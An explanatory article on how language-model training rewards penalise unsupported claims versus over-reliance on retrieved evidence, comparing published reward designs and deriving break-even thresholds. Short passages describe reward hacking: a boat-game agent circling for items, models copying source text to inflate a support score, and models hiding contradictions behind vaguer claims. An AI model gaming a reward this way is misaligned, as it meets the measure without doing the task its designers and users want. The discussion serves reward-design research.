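# Unequal and stepped penalties for grounding errors in language model training

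## What are under-grounded and over-grounded outputs, and how does a reward score them?

A large language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from documents it is given. Search assistants, legal research tools and company help desks rely on documents. A program fetches passages that look relevant and adds them to the question, and the model writes its answer using both. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A claim in the answer is grounded when the passages support it. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, LLM-AggreFact's public ranking of programs that test for grounding, defines it as logical support from the given context.

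A model can give an ungrounded answer even when it has the source document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which the newest models from four large developers added unsupported material in 6.5 to 19.2 percent of their summaries of a supplied text. Developers have therefore started to build grounding into training. The model produces answers, a program scores how well the evidence supports them, and the score contributes to the reward used to train the model. Some of these rewards also penalise the model for relying too heavily on the evidence, often with a smaller penalty than for unsupported material. Whether unequal penalties make sense depends first on what the score measures.

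### One question, three answers

Take an invented passage:

> The Elder Street footbridge hangs from four steel cables. In March 2019 inspectors found corrosion in two of them, and the city closed the bridge that week. It reopened in June 2021, after repairs that cost 2.1 million euros.

Someone asks why the city closed the bridge.

| Answer | How it uses the passage |
|---|---|
| "The city closed it because two cables had corroded. Road salt had caused the damage." | Adds a cause that the passage does not mention |
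| The whole passage, word for word | Contains the reason, plus a reopening date and a repair bill that nobody asked about |
| "Two of the four cables holding it up had rusted. The city shut it within days of finding out." | Explains the reason in new words, all of them supported |

The road-salt answer is under-grounded because it makes a claim that the evidence does not support. An answer is also under-grounded if the model skips evidence the task needs, for instance by answering from memory when a search would have found the passage. According to *GRIP* (2026), models often under-use retrieved text and fall back on what they learned in training, even where the two conflict. The pasted answer is over-grounded because it relies on the evidence more than the task requires. Citing a source after every clause of a simple reply is also over-grounding, as is searching for something the passage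 had already settled.

Both labels are descriptive rather than established terms in the literature. The closest existing term is probably "grounding strictness" from *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026). This scale runs from best-effort systems, where passages inform the answer but need not support each claim, to hard-grounded ones, which must support, cite, revise or withhold every claim. It describes how tightly a system constrains its model, not whether a particular answer is wrong. Whether an answer is over-grounded also depends on the task, since a lawyer who needs the exact wording of a clause wants it copied verbatim.

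### From sentences to a support share

People can't read millions of training answers, so a second program, called a checker, scores them. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a family of small checker models. Each takes one sentence and one document and returns a score, and the sentence counts as supported if the score exceeds 0.5. If there are several documents, support from any one of them is enough.

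Sentences are difficult to check because they can combine several claims. In an example from the same paper, a model summarises an interview about airline delays by writing that airlines blame weather and labour problems, and that experts disagree. That makes four claims, two about what airlines blame and two about what experts dispute. The expert in the interview rejects the labour excuse but accepts the weather one, so one of the four claims has no support and the whole sentence should fail. A checker of this type also gives the same label to claims that the document contradicts and claims it never mentions, whereas *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats refuted and ungrounded claims as different outcomes.

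To score a whole answer, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, take the fraction of its sentences that pass:

support share = (number of sentences with g ≥ κ) / n

Here g is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence, κ is the cut-off (0.5 in the experiments), and n is the number of sentences. Before the measure was used in training, *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) applied the same kind of fraction to evaluate finished models.

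With a perfect checker, the road-salt answer gets a support share of 0.5, while the pasted passage and the explanation both get 1. The support share therefore detects under-grounding but cannot distinguish a good explanation from a paste. A designer needs a second measurement to tell them apart, such as the fraction of words inside long verbatim matches with the source, which Pham and colleagues also compute.

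Real checkers make mistakes, and they pass unsupported claims more often than they reject supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson tested their own system on 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it passed and the share of unsupported claims it rejected, was about 79.5 percent, level with the best published result. Two commercial checkers, each used alone, passed about 89 percent of the supported claims but rejected only about 67 percent of the unsupported ones. For one of the two, the share of unsupported claims rejected ranged from 37 to 84 percent, depending on the dataset. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system they tested, though they released its prediction for every claim.

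These rates narrow the range of scores that a reward works with. If they held for every sentence, a fully supported answer would score 0.89 on average and a fully unsupported one 0.33. A fixed threshold on the measured score therefore corresponds to a different value of actual support.

### Grounded and true

Whether a document supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, notes that a correct answer can lack support and a supported answer can be false. If the city's engineers did blame road salt, the sentence about salt is true but still ungrounded, because the passage does not contain it. If whoever wrote the passage confused two bridges, every sentence of the careful explanation is grounded and false. Retrieved documents can also be stale, incomplete or planted by an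 adversary, so *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) warns against treating retrieval as grounding in itself.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) gives some idea of how often an ungrounded answer is still correct. The experiment put 1,000 factual questions to three commercial RAG products, three times each. The document collection did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so the paper counts any answer to them as a grounding violation, which it distinguishes from a factual hallucination, meaning a wrong answer. The products answered 74 times when they should have declined, and 45 of those answers were correct (6 of 12, 33 of 53 and 6 of 9 for the three products). The questions came from a public trivia set, which models can often answer from memory. They would presumably do much worse on a company's private files, which is the paper's reason for penalising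 an unsupported answer even when it happens to be right. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires work for the maker of one of the products, and 18 questions is a small sample.

A claim can also match its source and still not answer the reader's question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) documents search agents that find accurate evidence about a related question and answer that one instead. For example, an agent asked why the footbridge closed in 2012 might report the corrosion of 2019. Quoting the source does not prevent such errors. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) notes that a span can appear in the source without supporting the point it accompanies.

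### Where abstention fits

A model can also decline to answer. An abstention makes no claim, so it is neither under-grounded nor over-grounded. Karpowicz illustrates the options with a model that knows two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but does not know the outcome. The model can decline to answer, invent a 15 percent tariff cut, report the talks and admit that it does not know how they ended, or claim to know nothing about the talks, including the parts it knows.

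Abstention and over-grounding are easy to confuse because the same pressure can produce both. *Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate* (2024) tested prompts that told models to reason from the supplied context, and found that too much emphasis on the context sometimes led models to answer "unknown" when common sense or simple arithmetic would have given the answer. The models failed because they deferred to the context, but a reward function receives only the output, which is an abstention.

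The best-studied experiments on unequal penalties compare wrong answers with abstentions, so their results carry over to grounding penalties only by analogy. Do Rosario and colleagues, for instance, give 1 point for a correct answer, take away 4 for a wrong one and give 0 for declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model in its instructions how confident it must be before it answers. In both schemes the model must either answer or decline, and the better choice depends on its chance of being right. Grounding errors differ because a pasted paragraph still contains the answer, and a single reply can both invent a cause and paste a paragraph.

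### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reward function assigns a number, usually to the finished text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more probable. The model learns from its own answers, so nobody has to supply a better one for it to imitate.

Many of the experiments on grounding rewards use an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If the answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, answer i receives the advantage

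Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Group normalisation computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage as zero when all the rewards in a group are equal, so the model learns nothing from that group. Standard GRPO with one reward per answer gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the supported sentence about corroded cables and the unsupported one about road salt become more or less probable together.

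*DeepSeekMath* adds a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. For each token, let q be the probability under the reference model divided by the probability under the model in training. The penalty is q − ln q − 1, multiplied by a small weight (0.04 in that paper). It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It enters the training objective directly and does not change the advantage. The penalty does not measure grounding, and it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Some recipes drop it, as *AgentMath* (2025) did to encourage exploration.

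A grounding penalty is often a shaping term, an extra reward that guides learning alongside a main reward, such as a point for a correct answer. Shaping terms can lead to reward hacking, where the model raises the measured reward without achieving what the designer wanted. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case in which designers rewarded a program in a boat-racing game for collecting items as well as for winning. The boat circled one small area, picking up the same items without finishing the race. The paper points out that each shaping term gives the model one more reward to exploit. When the term is a support share, the obvious way to exploit it is to copy text from the source.

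### An invented reward with a band

A made-up reward will serve as a running example. It adds the following to a main reward of 1 for a correct answer:

- nothing if the grounding score lies between 0.5 and 0.9 inclusive;
- minus 0.3 if the score is below 0.5;
- minus 0.1 if the score is above 0.9.

The penalty ratio, which is the under-grounding penalty divided by the over-grounding penalty, is 3. Both are step penalties, meaning each jumps from zero to its full size at a threshold.

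The upper penalty is based on the assumption that a score close to 1 indicates copying. That is a poor assumption for short answers if the score is simply the share of sentences that are supported. An answer of ten sentences or fewer can exceed 0.9 only if every sentence passes. With a perfect checker, the good explanation of the bridge closure therefore gets a penalty of 0.1, the same as the pasted text, while the road-salt answer scores exactly 0.5 and gets no penalty. A second invented detail would leave the road-salt answer with one supported sentence in three and a penalty of 0.3.

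Group normalisation then changes what the charges are worth. Suppose GRPO samples four answers, all correct:

| Grounding score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | −1.63 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.82 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

The answer with a score of 1.0 is penalised by 0.1, but its normalised reward is zero because its reward equals the group's mean. If an answer inside the band replaces the one scoring 0.4, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the same over-grounded answer's normalised reward drops to −1.73, lower than the under-grounded answer's in the mixed group. In a group of four, a single penalised answer gets −1.73 whenever the other three rewards are equal, whether the penalty was 0.1 or 0.3. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses the same effect in groups of agents that all fail their task. When little else distinguishes the attempts,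 normalisation scales up a tiny shaping term until it has as much effect as a large difference in reward.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the normalised advantage unchanged. The constant cancels when the mean is subtracted, and the multiplier cancels in the division by σ. Many implementations add a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so the multiplier cancels only approximately when σ is very small. Even outside GRPO, adding the same constant to the reward for every possible outcome doesn't change how policies rank, because it shifts their expected rewards equally.

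Only the differences between rewards matter. Penalties of 0.3 below the band and 0.1 above it give the same training signal as bonuses of 0.3 inside the band, 0.2 above it and nothing below, because the second scheme adds 0.3 to every outcome in the first. Abstentions must get the same 0.3, since adding it only to answers would make declining less attractive. Two published designs can therefore set the same gaps between outcomes even if one uses mostly penalties and the other mostly bonuses.

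## Which training rewards punish the two errors unequally?

In most of the six scoring schemes compared here (five training rewards and one benchmark), an unsupported claim or a skipped search is penalized more heavily than the opposite error. The six are examples of different ways to set the penalties, and they can't show how common each way is. The heavier penalty ranges from 1.25 to 5 times the lighter one, but most of the experiments test a whole reward rather than the gap between two penalties. Where these schemes discourage over-grounding, they target needless tool calls or surplus citations, and none of the six formulas has a term for copied text.

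Because only the differences between rewards matter, the ratios below measure each error against the best available behaviour instead of against zero.

### Too little tool use and too much

Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, trained small language models to solve maths problems with a calculator, whose output plays the part of the evidence. A program first converts a written solution to each problem into a reference sequence of steps. If that sequence contains a calculation, the problem counts as needing the calculator. The tool part of the reward is worth at most 1 and takes one of two forms:

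calculator needed: 0.2 × (1 for making any call) + 0.2 × (share of calls with a recorded result) + 0.6 × (share of calls whose recorded result is what the calculator returns)

calculator not needed: 1 − 0.2 × (1 for making any call)

A model that skips a needed call scores 0 instead of 1. Needless calls lower the score by 0.2 in total, however many the model makes, so skipping a needed call is penalized five times as heavily. When the model can't tell whether a problem needs a call, making a call that works has the higher expected score if the chance that it is needed is above one in six.

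Two other rewards score the use of a search tool. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on questions that require facts from several documents. A checker examines each reasoning step and reports a gap if the retrieved text contradicts the step, concerns the wrong subject or is insufficient to support it. The reward depends on what the model does next. If the text was irrelevant or insufficient, the model earns 0.10 for searching again and loses 0.15 for continuing without a new search. It also loses 0.05 for repeating an earlier query almost word for word.

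In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to write peer reviews of scientific papers and another to write the authors' replies. Both can search an index of about 593,000 computer science papers. Training adds 1 to the reward for one or two rounds of searching, subtracts 1 for none, and subtracts 0.6 for more than two.

| Reward | Best behaviour | Tool skipped | Tool overused | Penalty ratio |
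|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 1.67 |
| Su and colleagues | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 1.25 |

The penalties alone have a ratio of 3 in the second row and 1.67 in the third. The true ratios are smaller because the rewards also include a bonus for the right behaviour, which the model loses whichever error it makes. The search reward for peer review punishes the two errors almost equally.

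The stated reasons for the penalties differ more than their sizes. Su and colleagues want to stop the agent from relying on memory, and they penalise long searches because an agent could keep searching to put off writing the review. Ji and colleagues hold that finding a gap without repairing it is a failure. Their smaller penalty is meant to stop the model from making a lazy query as a formality, so it targets gaming more than over-reliance on evidence.

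Dixit and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning often fails when a model omits a needed calculation, enters the wrong expression or ignores the result. That explains the large penalty for skipping the calculator, but not why the penalty for a needless call is a fifth as large. One possible justification is that the program reliably recognises only calculations that the dataset marks in a special format. Some calls that it counts as needless may therefore be useful, and a small penalty limits the harm from punishing them.

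The ratio of 5 probably matters less in training than it seems. Only 326 of the 7,473 training problems, about 4 percent, contain no marked calculation, so the penalty for needless calls rarely applies. Also, GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and whether a problem needs the calculator is fixed in advance, so the two penalties never occur in the same group. If attempts differed only in calculator use, group normalisation would cancel the size of the penalty, and a needless call would count as heavily as a skipped one. The ratio has an effect only because attempts also differ in other ways, above all in whether they earn the 2 points for a correct answer.

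The experiments on this reward remove or rearrange whole components, so they do not show whether 0.2 is a better penalty than 0.1 or 1. On GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.96 percent with the full reward, 81.74 percent without the tool reward, and 83.10 percent when a flat mixture of small rewards replaced the weighted groups. During reinforcement learning, the share of needed calls that the model made rose from 0.58 to 0.79, and the share of its calls that were appropriate rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The heavy penalty for omission did not visibly lead to indiscriminate calling, though GSM-8K offers few occasions for it.

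Ji and colleagues also tested the bonuses and penalties in their follow-up rewards together. Adding both raised exact-match accuracy from 34.2 to 35.4 percent on the model Qwen2.5-7B. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.9, so the gain could easily be noise. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding both lowered accuracy from 28.3 to 25.4 percent, below the 28.1 percent from rewarding the final answer alone. Ji and colleagues suspect this drop occurred because they tuned the reward sizes on Qwen.

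### A single invented reference

Su and colleagues treat citations far more strictly than searches. A program compares the title and identifier of every reference in a finished review with the log of papers that the agent retrieved. If any reference fails, the review incurs a penalty of 1, regardless of how many fail. They reason that a single fabricated reference destroys the credibility of the entire review. A real paper that the agent cites from memory also fails, because the program checks whether the agent retrieved the paper, not whether it exists.

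The same reward discourages excessive citation by deducting 0.6 for duplicate entries in the reference list and penalising reviews with more than 3.5 citations per source. The reward's definition does not give the size of the second penalty, so the exact ratio between the penalties for inventing sources and for over-citing is unknown.

Among errors with a known penalty, duplicate entries are the most similar to invented references. The trained reviewer averages 0.86 on the invented-reference term, so a clean list must receive a positive score, presumably 1. An invented reference would then lower the review's score by 2 points compared with a clean list, about 3.3 times the deduction for duplicates.

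On a held-out test set, training raised the reviewer's average for this term from −0.82 to 0.86. If a clean list does earn 1, the share of reviews without an invented reference rose from about 9 to about 93 percent. Annotators' preferences changed much less. They preferred the trained model's reviews to human-written ones in 85 percent of comparisons, up from 80 percent for the model before training. The curves for each part of the reward show that the agent learned to avoid ungrounded references under this penalty, but not whether a milder penalty, or one that grew with the number of invented references, would have worked as well.

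### Unsupported claims and omissions

A model can also avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. Two of the schemes weigh unsupported claims against omissions, which are a different error from over-grounding.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a customer-support agent for a company's referral programme, using old replies by human operators. The operators could see records that the agent could not, and the sources available to the agent did not fully support about a quarter of the factual claims in the operators' replies. The reward is therefore designed to make the agent reproduce only the claims that those sources support. It uses two measurements. Precision, p, is how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its claims. Coverage, c, is the share of the verified operator claims that its answer includes, adjusted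 for whether the answer meets the customer's need.

An early version of the reward combined them in a harmonic mean, 2pc/(p + c), which gives the same score if p and c swap values. The final version uses precision as a multiplier:

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

The full reward adds a component for retrieving evidence, caps the sum at 1 and multiplies it by penalty factors for breaking service rules and for malformed or overlong output. Leaving those parts aside, the two formulas compare as follows:

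| Precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean | Final formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Stoianov and colleagues dropped the harmonic mean because it gave zero to a fully supported answer that contained none of the operator's claims (fourth row), the same as to an answer with no support at all. The final formula gives the fully supported answer 0.30. Starting from a perfect answer, a loss of precision now lowers the reward about 1.4 times as much as an equal loss of coverage.

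The change has a larger effect on answers that are accurate but incomplete. For an answer with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.3, a small gain in coverage raises the harmonic mean nine times as much as an equal gain in precision, so adding claims raises the model's reward even if some of them lack support. Under the final formula, a gain in coverage still raises the reward about 1.2 times as much for this answer, although the paper calls the formula precision-dominant. Precision counts for more only when coverage is no more than about 0.43 below precision.

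This experiment comes closer than any other on these rewards to testing how to weigh the two errors. With the retrieval component and the penalty for rule-breaking held fixed, switching formulas lowered the share of text answers that a judge model flagged for hallucination from 17.2 to 12.3 percent. The judge also flagged violations of the service rules. The share of responses that addressed the customer's need rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the share of requests that the agent answered in text fell by 1.6 points. The benchmark has 500 conversations, so the number of flagged answers fell from about 69 to about 48. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same benchmark repeatedly to choose between rewards, which may make the results look better than they are. The comparison also doesn't establish that 0.3 is the best value for the constant.

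In an earlier comparison, neither measurement was enough alone. Rewarding only coverage produced an agent that met the customer's need in 86.8 percent of cases, but the judge flagged 76.7 percent of its text answers. Rewarding only precision lowered the share of flagged answers to 24.8 percent, but also lowered the share of cases where the need was met to 61.8 percent.

The same paper varied the weight of the retrieval component, which encourages the agent to look things up before answering. With a weight of 0.2, the share of answers flagged for unsupported claims fell from 32.5 to 26.7 percent, but the agent replied in text to fewer requests. At twice that weight, the flagged share was back up to 30.7 percent.

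*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) uses a blunter rule. This benchmark from the company Mercor tests models on everyday consumer tasks, each with a list of criteria, such as recommending a laptop within the user's budget. For many of the shopping and gaming criteria, a judge model checks whether the web sources support the claim that meets the criterion. A response scores 1 for meeting a criterion with a grounded claim, 0 for failing to meet it, and −1 for meeting it with an ungrounded claim. The stated intuition is that failing to help should be neutral, while making things up should count against the model.

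An unmet criterion scores 1 point less than a grounded success, and an ungrounded claim scores 2 points less. Stating a price that fits the budget therefore improves the expected score only if the price is more likely than not to be grounded. The required probability is much higher under the reward used by do Rosario and colleagues, which deducts 4 points for a wrong answer. Oddly, a response that invents a price within the budget scores −1, but one that invents a price above the budget scores 0, because its source is not checked once it has failed the criterion.

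Scoring ungrounded claims −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap between models on grounding checks. In tests from November 2025, GPT 5.1 passed 70.8 percent of these checks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0 percent. They would average 0.71 and 0.38 if ungrounded claims scored 0, but with −1 they average 0.42 and −0.24. On shopping criteria that ask for a link, Gemini 3 Pro scored −54 percent. ACE's scoring reflects a judgement about which error is worse, but because ACE is a benchmark, it provides no evidence about how such scoring would affect a model in training.

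### An equal penalty and a bonus for contradictions

Some rewards score inventing something the same as failing in another way. In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend items such as films in conversation. The recommendations have to come from a catalogue, and language models often suggest titles that are not in it. In the basic relevance score, an item earns 1 if the user liked it and it has not appeared earlier in the list. Repeated items, irrelevant items and items from outside the catalogue all earn 0. The penalty for an invented film is therefore the same as for a real film that the user doesn't want, a ratio of 1.

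The ranking score does penalize errors differently by position. It divides the relevance of the item in place k by log₂(k + 1), so a miss in first place loses twice as much as a miss in third. Both kinds of error score zero because this is the standard way to score ranked lists, not because of an argument that they are equally bad. The setting also gives less reason to single out invented titles. Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on example lists that contain only catalogue items, and it has to fill a set number of places, so it can't protect its score by leaving one blank.

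Zhu and colleagues focus on which words receive credit. Their method compares items at the same position across the sampled lists, so a bad item near the end does not share the reward for good items at the top. Su and colleagues instead apply one penalty to a whole review, including its sound citations.

Ji and colleagues go further and give a small bonus when their checker detects a contradiction between a step and the retrieved text. Apart from the follow-up rewards, each step earns a base reward:

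| What the checker finds | Base reward | Loss compared with a supported step |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Relevant but insufficient evidence | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Irrelevant evidence | −0.10 | 0.30 |

A claim that the evidence contradicts receives a smaller penalty than one that the evidence merely fails to establish. If the model retracts the claim in the next step, it earns another 0.15. A contradiction followed by a retraction that passes the checker earns 0.40 in total, the same as two supported steps.

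The argument for the bonus is that a penalty would teach the model to hide contradictions behind vaguer claims, which the checker is less likely to reject. When Ji and colleagues tested this by replacing the bonus with a penalty, contradictions declined steadily because the model wrote vaguer claims, but the penalty also reduced the share of answers supported by the evidence. With the bonus, contradictions became more common at first and then declined. The comparison covers only 200 training iterations, against 3,000 in a full run, so it does not show whether the difference would last.

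## When is a larger penalty for one error justified?

The penalty ratios in these six schemes rest mostly on their designers' judgement of which error is worse. One way to assess a ratio is to find which behaviour earns the most reward under it. Simple assumptions are enough to calculate how confident a model should be in a claim before making it, and how much evidence it should use when the right amount is unclear.

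### Break-even confidence

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, the error penalty. A model with probability p of being right gains 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. With λ = 1 it is 0.50, and with λ = 4.5 it is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right should therefore answer under the smaller penalty, where the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and decline under the larger one, where it is 0.7 − 1.35 = −0.65.

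*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation and also solves for λ. A designer who wants answers only above a confidence of p should set λ to p/(1 − p). The table shows what several penalties imply for a hypothetical model whose chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions.

| Error penalty λ | Break-even confidence | Questions worth answering | Accuracy on those questions |
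|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 88% |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | 18% | 91% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 95% |

Accuracy is higher than the break-even confidence because break-even is the lowest confidence at which a question is still worth answering. Increasing the penalty also raises the break-even confidence by less and less. Raising λ from 1 to 4.5 adds 32 percentage points, while doubling it from 4.5 to 9 adds only 8, and a break-even of 0.99 requires a penalty of 99.

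The rule is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* dealt with recognition systems that can refuse to classify an input. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) covers choices where either action can be a mistake, which is closer to the problem of grounding. Let q be the probability that a task needs a search, u the cost of skipping a needed search and o the cost of a needless one. Skipping costs qu on average and searching costs (1 − q)o, so the model should search when

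q > o/(u + o)

A ratio of 5 to 1 gives one in six, which is the figure for Dixit and colleagues' calculator reward. Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines.

In a grounding reward, p is the probability that the evidence supports a claim. The rule assumes p is known, so a model that estimates it badly will answer the wrong questions even under a well-chosen penalty. Under some scoring rules, the model therefore states its confidence and earns reward for reporting it honestly.

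### Stating the penalty in the question

A fixed λ suits only one level of risk. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but calls this impractical because harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. Its alternative is to print the threshold t and the matching penalty, t/(1 − t), in the question itself. Even a somewhat arbitrary penalty is then fair to the model, and a single model can in principle do well at every threshold. (The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

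The published version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes a small experiment. Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a statement of how wrong answers would be scored. When a wrong answer cost 1, stating the rule raised all four scores:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
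|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models barely reacted to the threshold. Moon tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Moon also tried giving the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly,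 they averaged 0.037. A high abstention rate may therefore be a response to the wording of the instruction and have little to do with the penalty.

Training can make a model respond better to an accuracy target in its prompt. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a different target in each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19 to 49 percent across eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, which was still short of the 0.9 target.

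### Aiming high when the right amount is unclear

Answering is a yes-or-no choice, but a model can rely on evidence to different degrees. Suppose an answer has an ideal number of citations, which the model can't know for certain. Each missing citation costs u and each surplus one costs o. Let F be the probability that the ideal number is no higher than the number the answer already has. One more citation saves u with probability 1 − F and wastes o with probability F, so adding it pays when

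u(1 − F) > oF, or F < u/(u + o)

The model should keep adding citations until F reaches u/(u + o). With a penalty ratio of 3 to 1, that is 0.75, so the model should aim for the 75th percentile of its distribution over possible numbers. With equal penalties, it should aim for the median. The same quantile rule solves the newsvendor problem in operations research, in which a seller must decide how many papers to stock before knowing the demand. It is also the formula for break-even confidence, with the penalty ratio u/o in place of λ.

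Suppose the ideal number of citations is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the penalty is 3 for each missing citation and 1 for each surplus one. Going from seven citations to eight avoids a penalty of 3 with probability 0.3 and adds a penalty of 1 with probability 0.7, so the expected penalty falls by 0.2. Going from eight to nine avoids a penalty of 3 with probability 0.2 and adds a penalty of 1 with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty rises by 0.2. Eight is therefore the best choice, with an expected penalty of 3.7, compared with 5.5 for five citations.

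The unequal penalty affects the target number of citations only because the model is uncertain about the ideal number. If it could predict that the ideal number was five, it would give five citations at any penalty ratio. A large ratio therefore causes the most over-citation on tasks where the model is least certain what the reader needs, and better information about the task would reduce over-citation without any change to the penalties.

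The rule also requires the penalty to rise in proportion to the distance from the ideal. If it rises with the square of the distance, the same 3:1 ratio shifts the best target less. For example, if the ideal level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best target is about 63 instead of 75. The rule doesn't apply to flat penalties. The invented reward with a band has a ratio of 3, but it applies the same 0.3 penalty to a grounding score of 0.49 as to a score of 0, so it gives the model no reason to aim at the 75th percentile.

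### Measured differences in harm

The simplest reason to penalize one error more is that it does more damage. Both errors have documented harms. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites the case of lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting research containing invented court cases they had believed were real.

The evidence on over-grounding is less dramatic. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people rate the answers of four commercial search assistants, and found that those with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful. The paper suggests this is because these assistants often copied or closely paraphrased web pages, including sentences that had little to do with the question. Four systems are too few to establish this pattern, but an over-grounding penalty should reflect this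 kind of loss of usefulness.

Neither case gives a ratio. To set one, a designer needs the average cost of each error in the same unit. Suppose a law firm finds that a paralegal paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes correcting an unsupported claim and ten minutes trimming a pasted paragraph. The errors then cost $20 and $10, a ratio of 2. If one unsupported claim in a thousand escapes notice and leads to a $5,000 fine, the ratio rises only to 2.5, because such a rare fine adds just $5 to the average cost of an unsupported claim.

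The ratio would differ at another firm or for another task. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They also note that OpenAI's published specification for model behavior only ranks the outcomes: a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. Any positive λ satisfies this ranking, so the ranking is compatible with every break-even confidence between 0 and 1. Knowing that unsupported claims are worse is therefore not enough to choose a ratio of 3 over 1.25.

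### Errors that the checker misses

A larger penalty can be justified when one error is harder to catch, even if both do equal harm. If a checker catches only half of the unsupported claims, the penalty for each catch must double to keep the average penalty per unsupported claim the same. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) applied this reasoning to the law, where a larger fine can make up for a smaller chance of conviction. The argument also applies well to reinforcement learning, because the algorithm makes a behaviour more or less likely according to the reward it earns over many samples.

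Courts sometimes convict the innocent, and checkers sometimes flag supported claims. Let d be the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, f the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake, and k the penalty per flag. An unsupported claim then costs kd on average and a supported one kf. To make the difference between them equal to the harm h, the designer needs

k = h/(d − f)

If the checker catches half of the unsupported claims and raises no false alarms, k is 2h. If it also flags a tenth of the supported claims, k rises to 2.5h, and the model loses an average of 0.25h on each supported claim.

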